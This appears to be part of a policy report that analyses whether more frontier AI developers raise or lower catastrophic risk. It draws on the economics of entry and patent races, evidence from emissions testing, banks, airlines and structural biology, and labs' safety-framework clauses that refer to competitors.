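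The budget is too small for the ambition, since it would pay for only about two training runs at California's threshold and the state divided it among several teams. LG's model, one of those that passed the first review, took about 1.5 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a seventieth of the threshold. A developer working at that scale can sometimes get close to the leaders on test scores, partly by learning from their published models, but would struggle to overtake them.

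The European plan is larger, but it pays for data centres rather than a developer. Its five sites would have about 500,000 chips in total. SpaceXAI had the equivalent of 615,000 H100s at the end of 2025, though each newer chip at the sites would count as several H100s. The sites would serve many users, but they could lower costs for Mistral, the European company closest to the frontier, if it got a large share of one site for long enough.

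The Gulf states have the money to compete, but have used much of it to back existing American labs. The first part of the Abu Dhabi campus is for OpenAI. An Abu Dhabi fund has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and Saudi Arabia's state AI company, Humain, put $3 billion into xAI. Some of their own models are adaptations, such as K2 Think, which a university in Abu Dhabi built on a version of Qwen. The programmes also depend on American permission, since the November rule restored licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

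India mainly wants wide access and models for its own languages. Its five-year AI budget would cover about nine days of OpenAI's planned computing spending for 2026. Sarvam, a start-up that receives subsidised chips, first adapted a model from Mistral and then trained its own.

None of the nine developers near the frontier in late 2026 came out of these four programmes. China has been more successful at combining state support with frontier development, but its labs also had private investors, a huge home market and many experienced researchers. Sovereign programmes have so far increased the number of organisations that hold capable models, and in the Gulf they have made incumbents richer.

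This affects safety because who receives the money can matter more than the total. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, a large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can be careful without losing its lead. Several small subsidies to evenly matched developers would not have this effect.

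### A cautious public developer

A state could also enter the race to make it safer. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, additional private firms make the race riskier, but a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would offer a safer path to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful.

The payoffs from the earlier example suggest why private labs might respond. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, and doom has a payoff of −100 for everyone. If each private lab would have a 40 per cent chance of causing doom if it won, winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 to a lab. Losing to a private rival is worth −40, so beating that rival gains the lab 60. Losing to a public project with a 5 per cent risk of doom is worth −5, so beating the project gains the lab only 25, which gives it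 less reason to sacrifice safety for speed.

The public project must also have a real chance of winning. Suppose two private labs work at the same speed and the public project works at half that speed, and each one's chance of being first is proportional to its speed. The public project then wins 20 per cent of the time. Even if the private labs don't change their behaviour, the overall risk of doom falls from 40 to 33 per cent. But AGI arrives about a fifth sooner, unless the project takes its chips and engineers from the private labs or persuades them to slow down. If the public project worked at only a seventieth of a private lab's speed, it would win less than 1 per cent of the time and the risk would barely change.

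A subsidised developer also has to be much more careful than its rivals to make a disaster less likely. Jensen and colleagues found that subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often raises the risk, because the extra competition does more harm than the developer's caution does good. Governments would find it hard to know in advance whether a developer was careful enough, and a cautious project might become less so after falling behind a foreign rival.

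UChicago Harris names Switzerland as a country advancing a similar approach. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public language model, along with its weights, training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion word fragments. Training it took about 6 × 10^24 operations (by the usual rule of six per parameter per fragment), around a seventieth of what xAI used for Grok-3. Apertus is a good example of openness in the public interest, but it gives private labs no reason to slow down.

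The South Korean, Indian and European programmes also lack the capacity to win, and their main goals are independence and economic growth. The Gulf states finance labs that are already racing. A large American project would have enough computing power, but the "Manhattan Project" that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended is the opposite of cautious. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* quotes the recommendation, which describes a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A large American project might also need so many chips that nobody else could train frontier models, so even a cautious project would have no private competitors to influence.

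## What other industries show about entry and R and D

Economic theory gives at least as much reason to expect a market to have too many firms as too few, because a new firm's profit can come mostly from customers it takes from its rivals. A government that pays for an extra developer assumes that the market would otherwise have too few.

### Why free entry can bring too many firms

*Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) compares the number of firms that enter a market freely with the number a hypothetical planner would choose to maximise total surplus, which is firms' profits plus what customers gain by paying less than a product is worth to them. The planner can set the number of firms but not their prices or output.

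Economists have proved that free entry brings in too many firms if all the firms sell the same product, the price is higher than the cost of making another unit, and each new firm raises total output but reduces the existing firms' sales. They call this loss of sales to new firms business stealing.

In the earlier free-entry example, the market is 64 times the fixed cost (k = 64). The table shows the effects of a fourth firm joining three others, as multiples of the fixed cost.

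| Who is affected | Change |
|---|---|
| The fourth firm earns 2.56 and pays its fixed cost of 1 | +1.56 |
| The three existing firms each earn 2.56 instead of 4 | −4.32 |
| Customers pay a lower price | +2.48 |
| Total | −0.28 |

The fourth firm enters because it gains 1.56, although everyone together loses 0.28. With N firms, one more adds about S/(N + 1)³ to total surplus before its fixed cost F, where S is the size of the market. The best number is the one at which this equals F:

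(N + 1)³ = k, so N = ∛k − 1

Under free entry, the number of firms is N = √k − 1. At k = 64, seven firms enter, although three would be best. The gap widens in larger markets: 13 firms enter where five would be best, and 26 where eight would be best. But the waste shrinks as a share of the surplus the market could produce, from 7.8 per cent with seven firms to 3.8 per cent with 26.

Excess entry is worse if the firms behave as a cartel. Total output is then the same however many firms there are, so one firm is enough. But at k = 64, sixteen firms enter and spend all of the cartel's profit on fixed costs.

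Free entry can also lead to too few firms, though under the same conditions the shortfall is never more than one. That shortfall matters a great deal when the right number is two. If two firms with identical products would start a price war, the second stays out, and the resulting monopoly can eliminate up to a quarter of the potential surplus.

Mankiw and Whinston suggest an entry tax, such as a licence fee, where entry is excessive. In the example, a fee between 1.56 and 3 times the fixed cost would keep the fourth firm out but still let three enter. They also warn that removing an artificial barrier to entry could reduce welfare.

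### Variety, shared knowledge and shared danger

The result can reverse if firms sell different products. A new firm then gives customers a new choice, but it can't collect the full value of that choice in its price. Free entry may bring too many firms or too few, depending on whether this benefit outweighs business stealing. *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* (Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras, 2014) showed that entry is always too low when a new firm increases its rivals' business instead of taking it.

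The spread of knowledge between firms is also a reason to favour more entry. A lab that publishes its methods saves other labs some research and doesn't get paid for it. But if each entrant adds to the danger, the hazard externality is a reason to favour less entry.

The same calculation can include all these effects. The table shows how the best number of developers at k = 64 depends on what each one adds for others, beyond the effects on price and profit above.

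| Effect of each developer on others, as a multiple of its fixed cost | Best number |
|---|---|
| Benefit of 0.85 | 7 |
| Benefit of 0.5 | 4 |
| None | 3 |
| Harm of 1 | 2 |
| Harm of 4 | 1 |

Under free entry, seven firms enter in every row because none of them takes these effects into account. Seven firms would be justified only if each provided benefits to others worth about 85 per cent of its fixed cost.

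The best number of developers falls from three to two once the expected harm exceeds 0.56 times the fixed cost. If staying at the frontier costs $25 billion a year, as in the rough estimate based on OpenAI's spending, the threshold is about $14 billion a year. A one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a catastrophe costing $14 trillion is an expected harm of that size. Anyone who takes catastrophic risk from AI seriously is likely to put the expected harm higher, so the hazard can easily matter more than variety or price.

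But the calculation assumes that each developer adds its own hazard, which isn't true in Polborn's model. Shared knowledge may also belong on the harmful side of the table if it mainly helps labs reach dangerous capabilities sooner.

### Two patent races with opposite answers

The number of firms affects how fast an industry innovates and how much it wastes. In a patent race, several firms do research and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. An extra rival makes each firm spend more in one early model of these races and less in another.

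In both, a firm's spending x buys a success rate h, which is its chance of making the discovery per unit of time. Let a be the combined success rate of its rivals, r the discount rate and V the prize. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that each firm pays for its research at the start. Its expected profit is then

Vh/(h + a + r) − x

Lee and Wilde (1980), in a reply with the same title, assumed that each firm keeps paying x until somebody wins. Leaving out a further fixed cost of joining the race, its expected profit is

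(Vh − x)/(h + a + r)

Suppose the prize is 100, the discount rate is 10 per cent a year, and the cost of research rises with the square of the success rate. To make the two models comparable, research costs in each are set so that two competing firms would each have a success rate of 20 per cent a year.

| Firms | Paid at the start: spending per firm | Average wait for the discovery | Paid as the race runs: spending per firm, per year | Average wait for the discovery |
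|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 5.2 years | 4.3 | 6.6 years |
| 2 | 12.0 | 2.5 years | 7.5 | 2.5 years |
| 3 | 10.1 | 1.8 years | 9.2 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 7.3 | 1.3 years | 10.8 | 10 months |

If firms pay at the start, each firm beyond the second makes the others spend less, because they are less likely to win back their money. Going from one firm to two can raise spending, as it does here. If firms pay as they go, each firm compares winning now with staying in the race. With two firms, staying in is worth 25, so winning now gains 75. With five, staying in is worth only 10, so winning now gains 90 and each firm tries harder. Castañeda (1993), in a survey also called *Market Structure and Innovation*, confirms that the disagreement is entirely due to how firms pay.

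In each model, the discovery comes sooner with more firms. In Loury's model, the extra firm's effort more than makes up for the reduced effort of the others. He also found that firms spend too much even when their number is fixed, because each ignores the damage to its rivals' chances. In the example, two firms that pay at the start spend 12 each, but they would earn the most together by spending 5 each.

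Frontier labs pay both running and upfront costs. Anthropic's short-term contracts for computing power resemble the running cost in Lee and Wilde's model, while its ten-year contracts are closer to the upfront payment in Loury's. So we can't tell from the theory whether another rival makes each lab spend more, but the theory suggests that another rival brings the next breakthrough closer.

Doraszelski (2003) points out that past research has no value in either model, because a firm's chance of success depends only on what it spends now. This means no firm can build up a lead, so Fudenberg and colleagues argue that these contests are not really races.

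When experience counts, the effect of a newcomer depends on how far behind it starts. According to Gilbert's survey, in models where enough accumulated research guarantees success, a newcomer that is far behind doesn't change the leader's pace. Doraszelski found in simulations that if success is uncertain, a follower may work harder to catch up while the leader relies on what it already knows.

### The inverted U

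Economists have argued about competition and innovation since at least 1942, when Joseph Schumpeter linked innovation to large firms with market power. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from a new technology because the new profits replace ones it already earns. In Reinganum's model, the incumbent invests less than the newcomer for the same reason.

*Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), by Philippe Aghion and four co-authors, combined the two effects. Suppose two firms with equally good technology earn 40 each, but if one pulls ahead, it earns 100 and the other earns nothing. Pulling ahead then raises a firm's profit by 60, and catching up raises it by 40. If tougher competition cuts the profits of equally matched firms to 10 each, pulling ahead raises a firm's profit by 90, but catching up raises it by only 10.

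Tougher competition speeds up innovation in industries where firms have similar technology and slows it down where one firm is behind. When competition is intense, one of the evenly matched firms soon gets ahead, so more industries have a laggard with little reason to innovate. As competition increases, overall innovation therefore rises at first and then falls.

Aghion and his co-authors studied how competition affected innovation in 311 listed British firms across 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and treated lower profit margins as a sign of stronger competition. Patenting was highest at intermediate levels of competition. To separate cause from effect, they used policy changes such as privatisations and the European single market, which altered competition for reasons mostly unrelated to patenting.

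Later studies have not found the same shape everywhere. Aamir Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. Juan Correa (2012) re-examined the British data and found a break in the early 1980s, when the United States created a special appeals court for patent cases. Before the break, more competition was associated with more patents, but afterwards there was no clear relationship. Patents may have become a worse measure of innovation as the law changed.

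Even a reliable inverted U would not show the best number of firms, since a market with two firms can have thinner margins than one with ten. Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, cite a 2008 analysis by Xavier Vives in which two kinds of increased competition have opposite effects: firms innovate less when they have more competitors, but more when their products become easier to substitute.

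Gilbert reads the wider evidence as showing that the effect of competition on innovation depends on the type of innovation. Large firms gain more from better production methods because they apply each saving to more output. A technique that cut the cost of running models by 10 per cent would have saved Anthropic about $270 million at its 2025 level of use, but Z.ai only about $2 million at its 2025 rate of spending. For new products, he finds little evidence that monopoly promotes innovation and some evidence that competition does.

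### Intel and AMD

Industries differ in many ways besides competition, so comparing them makes it hard to isolate competition's effect. Goettler and Gordon avoided this problem by studying one industry, personal computer processors, in which Intel and AMD made about 95 per cent of sales. Their data cover 1993 to 2004 and include each firm's prices, sales, costs and research spending, as well as its processors' performance on speed tests, which measures innovation more directly than patents do.

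Nobody could observe the processor market without AMD, so Goettler and Gordon built a model of how Intel and AMD set prices and invest, and how customers decide when to upgrade. They chose the model's parameters to match real data, then simulated other market structures. The innovation rate is the chance that the best processor improves by one step, or about 20 per cent, in a given quarter.

| Market | Innovation rate |
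|---|---|
| Two equal firms, both like Intel | 0.501 |
| Intel and AMD | 0.599 |
| Intel alone | 0.624 |
| A planner who maximises total surplus | 0.869 |

Intel would have innovated about 4 per cent faster without AMD. Processors don't wear out, so a monopolist competes with the chips it has already sold and must make better ones to get customers to upgrade. It can also charge more for the improvement than it could with a rival. Two equal firms innovate least because price competition leaves them little profit from a better chip.

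Customers would still have been worse off without AMD, by about $12 billion a year, because prices would have been 50 per cent higher. The monopoly would also have spent twice as much on research as the two firms together ($1.67 billion a quarter instead of $0.83 billion) for that 4 per cent.

The study also simulates Intel shutting AMD out of part of the market, as AMD had accused it of doing. Innovation is fastest when Intel has half the market to itself, and customers benefit most when it has 40 per cent to itself. Innovation can therefore be faster with a weak competitor than with an equal one or none.

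These results depend on the industry. In the simulations, two firms innovate faster than one if customers care a lot about quality and little about price, or if new customers arrive quickly enough. Two firms also innovate faster when knowledge spillovers are moderate, but slower when spillovers are large or absent. Without spillovers, a firm that falls seven steps behind gives up, and the leader then puts in less effort.

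### Mergers among hard-disk makers

The processor study compares one firm with two. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) studied an industry with more firms, which shrank from about a dozen companies to three between 1996 and 2016, mostly through mergers. In their model, firms take turns deciding whether to invest, merge, close or carry on. Igami and Uetake estimated demand and production costs from sales data, and inferred the costs of innovating and merging from what the firms did.

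One study found that a firm's incentive to innovate rises as the number of firms grows from one, then levels off. A monopolist that innovates would mostly replace its own profits, as Arrow argued, while a firm with rivals also gains by innovating before they do.

Igami and Uetake's (2019) slides on the same research present simulations of stricter and looser merger rules. Each row shows a rule that blocks every merger once the industry is down to a given number of firms.

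| Mergers blocked at | Average number of firms | Mergers | Firms that close or leave | Innovations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 firm (so a monopoly can form) | 5.80 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 45.5 |
| 2 firms | 6.12 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 47.8 |
| 3 firms | 6.24 | 4.2 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| 4 firms | 6.32 | 3.6 | 8.1 | 49.4 |
| 6 firms | 6.46 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 50.5 |

Preventing a monopoly adds 5 per cent to the number of innovations, preventing a duopoly adds another 2 per cent, and each further step adds about 1 per cent. These differences are small partly because the simulated industry has many firms for most of the period under any rule, so they understate the effect of a long-lasting monopoly.

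Strict merger rules also have a drawback, because firms that can't sell themselves to a competitor close more often, and the hope of a good sale price is one reason to stay in business and invest. The best threshold depended on the details of the model. A draft by Igami and Uetake (2016) recommended stopping mergers at five firms, whereas the published paper concludes that three is about right. The 2019 simulations found slightly higher welfare at four to six firms than at three, and significantly lower welfare at one or two. The evidence for avoiding a monopoly or duopoly is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular threshold between three and six.

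*Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) examines the hard disk drive industry after mergers reduced it from five makers to three. It tracks research spending, patents, new products and the cost of storage to users. Seagate's innovation increased after the mergers, while Western Digital's results were mixed. Two companies are too few to show a general effect, but these results give no sign that innovation collapsed with three firms left.

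### What carries over to frontier AI

Business stealing probably occurs among frontier AI developers, because they have enormous fixed costs, charge more than it costs to run their models, and compete for many of the same customers. But where the market can support only a few firms, free entry brings in only slightly more than the best number. At k = 16, for example, three firms enter and the best number is two.

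The cube-root rule applies less well to AI. It assumes that each firm's fixed cost stays the same when another enters, but frontier labs raise their spending to outdo each other, as in Sutton's model. Their AI models also differ enough for customers to value having a choice. The rule therefore illustrates a bias in how many firms enter a market, but it can't be used to calculate how many AI developers there should be.

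AI customers seem to care a lot about quality, and new ones are arriving fast. In Goettler and Gordon's simulations of the processor market, both conditions make two firms more likely to innovate faster than one. Their findings about durability are harder to apply to AI, because most customers rent access to a model and have no old one to keep using. Open-weight models are an exception, because a company that has downloaded one can keep using it, and a developer has to offer something clearly better to win that company over.

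Both industry studies suggest that the number of firms has a modest effect on the speed of innovation. Going from one firm to two lowered innovation by 4 per cent for processors (20 per cent if the firms were equal) and raised it by 5 per cent under the hard-disk merger rules. Adding firms beyond three made very little difference. If AI were similar, merging nine frontier developers into four would hardly slow AI development.

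Gan's model predicts a much larger effect, with the takeoff period falling from 28 months with two labs to 18 with three. Part of the difference arises because Gan's labs compete for one lasting lead, whereas a disk maker that missed one generation could compete for the next. The industry studies are therefore a better guide if AI remains a series of product generations than if a single lab could pull permanently ahead.

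The largest difference between these industries and AI is in what counts as a good outcome. The processor and hard-disk studies treat faster innovation as a benefit, and the planner in Goettler and Gordon's simulations improves chips 45 per cent faster than they improved under Intel and AMD. If faster progress in AI raises the risk of a catastrophe, the same finding can support the opposite policy. A monopoly that innovated faster than two firms would be more dangerous for that reason, and a price war that left labs too little profit to train larger models could reduce the risk.

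However, innovation can also improve safety, for example by producing better ways to detect a model's hidden flaws. Competition could encourage that kind of research or crowd it out. Processor speeds and counts of new disk technologies can't show which, because they measure only how fast the product improves.

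## Whether more rivals lead firms to cut safety

The case for fewer frontier developers assumes that firms take less care when they have more rivals. Researchers have tested similar ideas in vehicle inspection, banking, aviation and biology. Competition reduced care in some of these settings but not all.

### Garages that pass cars they should fail

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes. Most drivers want to pass, and those who fail can take their next test and their repairs elsewhere. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles.

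Each extra competitor raised the chance that a car passed by about 0.07 to 0.12 percentage points, depending on which other factors the analysis took into account. Because 7 per cent of cars fail, even the lowest figure means that each extra competitor leads garages to wrongly pass about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until there were about six competitors.

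Two other results count against the possibility that cleaner cars in crowded districts produced this pattern. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, were no more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had almost no effect on test results for cars built from 2001 onward, whose tests were harder to manipulate. New garages reacted to each competitor about four times as strongly as established ones. But they started out stricter, and by the study's estimates they became more lenient than established garages only when they had five or more competitors.

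The effect is small compared with the total amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20 to 50 per cent of the cars that should fail. The fixed price may also matter, because a garage that can't offer a discount has fewer honest ways to attract customers.

Carmakers have cheated on emissions too. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating. The research measured competition by each company's market share and by the number of similar models a buyer could choose.

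The closest parallel to the garages may be the external auditors that the White House accord calls for. If labs choose and pay their auditors, one that fails a model could lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

### Two theories of risky banks

A bank's licence, or charter, is worth more when the bank can expect high profits for years. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that competition makes charters less valuable and so gives owners less to lose if the bank fails.

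In a hypothetical example, a bank can earn a safe 5 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of earning 12 and a 10% chance of ruining the bank. Deposit insurance repays the depositors if the bank fails, so the owners lose only the charter. The gamble's expected value to the owners is 10.8 minus a tenth of the charter's value. If the charter is worth 80, the gamble is worth 2.8, so the bank chooses the safe return. If competition reduces the charter's value to 40, the gamble is worth 6.8 and the bank takes it.

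Keeley tested the theory on 85 large American bank holding companies, using data from 1970 to 1986, and found that banks took more risk as their charters lost value. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, found that valuable charters did less to restrain banks' risk-taking in later years. They thought stricter supervision and larger capital reserves helped to explain the change.

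In *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005), Boyd and de Nicoló pointed out that competition can also make banks safer, because a bank with few rivals charges more interest, which pushes its borrowers to take risks. Suppose a borrower can earn 20 for certain, or earn 40 with a 40 per cent chance and otherwise go bankrupt. If the interest is 5, the safe project leaves the borrower 15 and the risky one 14 on average. If the interest is 8, the safe project leaves 12 and the risky one 12.8 on average, so the borrower chooses the risky project, and the bank loses money if it fails. Boyd and de Nicoló called the evidence on competition and bank risk "mixed".

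*Bank Risk Taking* finds that banks with more market power over depositors take significantly less credit risk. But *The Benefits of Branching* reports that loan losses fell sharply after American states lifted limits on where banks could open branches. Those reforms increased competition, but they also let banks spread their risks across regions.

The effect of competition among banks is hard to isolate, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. A thriving town attracts both banks and borrowers, so comparing towns that have many banks with towns that have few can mislead. The ideal experiment would randomly vary the barriers to entry across otherwise identical towns.

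*The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) compares nineteenth-century American towns whose populations had just passed 6,000 with towns that had stayed just below that line. Founding a national bank took twice as much capital in a town above the line. When a census put a town above it, the higher requirement applied to new banks but not to existing ones.

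In a 2019 draft, Carlson and colleagues report that towns above the line gained 0.25 to 0.3 fewer new national banks over the next decade. Existing banks' lending grew 13 to 15 percentage points less, and their failure rate was about 5 points lower. That effect is large compared with the average failure rate of 4 per cent, so its exact size is probably uncertain. Competition made these banks riskier even though they had no deposit insurance and could not expect a bailout.

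Lending also slowed in towns where the number of banks did not change. The banks were apparently responding to the threat of entry. If AI developers behave the same way, low barriers could make them take more risk even if no new developer enters, and counting developers would miss part of the effect of low barriers.

### Airlines with thin profits

In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986, the economist Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and incidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. This fits the idea that firms under financial pressure spend less on safety. But accidents are rare, so the size of the effect is hard to estimate.

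The study measured profits, not the number of competitors, and profits can also fall because of a recession or expensive fuel. Congress deregulated American airlines in 1978 and many new carriers entered the market, yet the accident rate continued its long decline. Better aircraft and government safety inspectors may have outweighed any harm from competition.

### Scientists who fear being second

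Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied how competition affects the quality of work in structural biology. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins, and the first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. They deposit their results in a public database, and Hill and Stein measured quality using the database's scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data.

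They used what scientists knew in advance about each protein to predict how many citations it would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

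Promising proteins might be harder to study. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission was to map many proteins and who cared less about publishing first. Among these groups, quality fell less as a protein's promise rose, which suggests that racing explains part of the drop.

They also surveyed 309 structural biologists about an imaginary project. Half read that another team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and the other half read that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score on a list of quality checks was 3.4 per cent lower, and they were 5 to 10 per cent less likely to plan the most important checks, such as repeating key experiments.

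But when Hill and Stein directly compared work on proteins that scientists had raced to study with work on other proteins, they found almost no difference in quality. They think this is because scientists respond to the rivals they fear, which a record of actual races measures poorly. When they used an indirect method to correct for this, they found that competition had a large effect. That finding depends on accepting the method, though the survey supports it.

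The damage was also mostly temporary, because later teams redid many of the poor structures, at an estimated total cost of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. A developer that released a catastrophically unsafe AI model might not be able to correct its mistake.

### Who sees the risk and who suffers

Much of the disagreement makes sense if competition encourages whatever the paying customer, or whoever else rewards the firm, can see and wants.

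| Setting | Who can see carelessness | Who bears the harm | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions tests | The garage, and sometimes the driver | Everyone who breathes the air | More lenient tests |
| Banks | Supervisors and investors, in part | Owners, depositors and sometimes taxpayers | Mixed, but riskier in the best natural experiment |
| Airlines | Inspectors, and the public after a crash | Passengers, crew and the airline | Not measured directly; accidents kept falling after deregulation |
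| Protein structures | Other scientists, after publication | Scientists who rely on the result | Faster and lower-quality work |

Competition among garages that test vehicle emissions works against safety, because drivers benefit from a lenient test while other people breathe the fumes. An airline loses aircraft and customers in a crash, and inspectors limit how much it can cut spending on safety. In biology, anyone can look up the quality scores of researchers' work, but the credit still goes mainly to whoever was first. Making safety visible is therefore not enough if firms are rewarded for speed.

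The banking results also depend on who chooses the risk, which is the bank in Keeley's theory and the borrower in Boyd and de Nicoló's.

Competition can give AI developers reasons both to improve safety and to neglect it. It should encourage them to fix faults that customers notice, such as invented facts or deleted files. But customers can seldom judge catastrophic risks and would bear only a small part of the harm. Some may even prefer weaker safeguards, because a cautious model also refuses harmless requests. Competition is therefore less likely to make developers reduce catastrophic risks, although they still have a reason to prevent a catastrophe that could destroy their own companies.

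### Clauses that let a lab follow its rivals

Several developers take their competitors' behaviour into account in their safety frameworks, the documents in which a company explains how it will handle severe risks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined these frameworks in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for GovAI, a research centre in London. Of the 13 organisations that had published a framework by October 2025, at least six measured the danger of their models partly against what others had already released.

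In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that it would then add only a small amount of risk. It promised that if it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. The first version of the policy, in 2023, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the authorities.

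OpenAI's framework of April 2025 set more conditions for weakening safeguards. The company had to rigorously confirm the competitor's release, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It also had to stay more protective than the competitor. That condition should prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but the least careful developer would still determine how far everyone else could weaken their safeguards.

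The other four were vaguer:

- Google DeepMind could adjust a model's security if similar public models had weaker security. In September 2025 it removed a broader line that made its adoption of the framework depend on what others did.
- Meta counted a model as critically dangerous only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model.
- Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models.
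- Amazon asked whether a model gave material help beyond existing tools and public research.

The companies argue that safeguards on a model achieve little if a terrorist can already use an equally capable model without them. Williams and colleagues reply that the terrorist may not know about the unprotected model, may find it hard to use, or may get further by combining the two. A company would also have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, and companies struggle to assess even their own.

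The argument is even weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. If a lab with 50 million users drops a safeguard against dangerous medical advice and a lab with 500 million then does the same, the number of people exposed rises elevenfold. The risk that a model escapes control also rises with each unprotected model.

Under these clauses, each additional developer makes it more likely that a lab will have an excuse to weaken its safeguards. If each lab has an independent 5 per cent chance each year of releasing a dangerous model with weak safeguards, a lab with two rivals has a 10 per cent chance of getting that excuse in a given year, and a lab with eight rivals has a 34 per cent chance. Open-weight releases can provide the same excuse.

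Williams and colleagues mention reasons a company might choose not to use such a clause. A good safety record can attract customers and staff. A company that recognised a danger and then weakened its protections against it would also find it hard to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable.

Developers often revise their safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more dangerous models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. *Time* reported that Anthropic now promised a delay only if its leaders believed that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that one company's commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". This is unusually direct evidence that rivalry weakened a safety commitment, but it does not show whether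 two rivals would have had the same effect as eight.

### What rivalry has done to testing

Press reports describe several launches in which developers hurried:

- In 2023 Bloomberg reported that a Google manager had overruled staff who thought its chatbot Bard was not ready. Google was trying to catch up with ChatGPT.
- In 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week. The launch came a day before Google's annual conference for developers. OpenAI denied cutting corners.
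- In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now gave some testers days, where one tester of GPT-4 had had six months. Its sources blamed competition, while OpenAI said that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed employees, and shorter tests are not always worse. OpenAI had fewer serious competitors when it tested GPT-4, but less was known about what that model could do, which is another reason to test it for longer.

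Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release, partly for fear of starting a race. ChatGPT came out that November, and Anthropic released Claude within four months. Anthropic seems to have held back only while doing so could still prevent a race.

Rivalry can also improve safety work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Each found faults in the other's models and could describe them more freely than a company usually describes its own. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not have stopped a dangerous release.

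Some developers added safeguards in a crowded market. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections before it knew whether the model required them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Competition evidently did not prevent these safeguards, though the companies may have feared lawsuits or regulation more than losing a few customers.

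Both good and bad practices have spread between developers. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that year, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Clauses about competitors then spread similarly, from Anthropic in October 2024 to Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI that April. Imitation only partly explains the frameworks, since many companies had promised governments at a summit in Seoul to publish one.

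The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped prepare, warns that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management, and that they have reasons to keep important information private. Bengio and colleagues base these warnings on companies' incentives and do not measure how much less testing a company does when it gains a competitor.

### The data that would settle it

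None of this evidence establishes how the number of frontier developers affects the effort each puts into safety. The studies with the best designs cover other industries, and the reports from AI labs describe single launches with many possible causes. Even the experiment in which people raced each other and chose between safe and unsafe moves always had two players.

A convincing study would need records that labs rarely publish. For every major model, these would show when training ended, how long testers had, how much computing power and staff time went into safety, and which problems remained at launch. Researchers would also need each lab's plan from before a competitor acted, to see whether the lab shortened its tests in response.

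Researchers would then need changes in competition that had nothing to do with safety. They could use a competitor's surprise launch to study how labs react to a narrower lead. To study the effect of the number of developers, they would need an event that let a new lab enter or kept one out, such as a sudden change in access to chips. The November 2026 rule on remote computing might be such an event for Chinese labs, but it also affects US-China relations and the cost of safety research. SB 53's revenue threshold resembles the old population cutoff for banks, but a company can influence its revenue more easily than a bank could influence a census.

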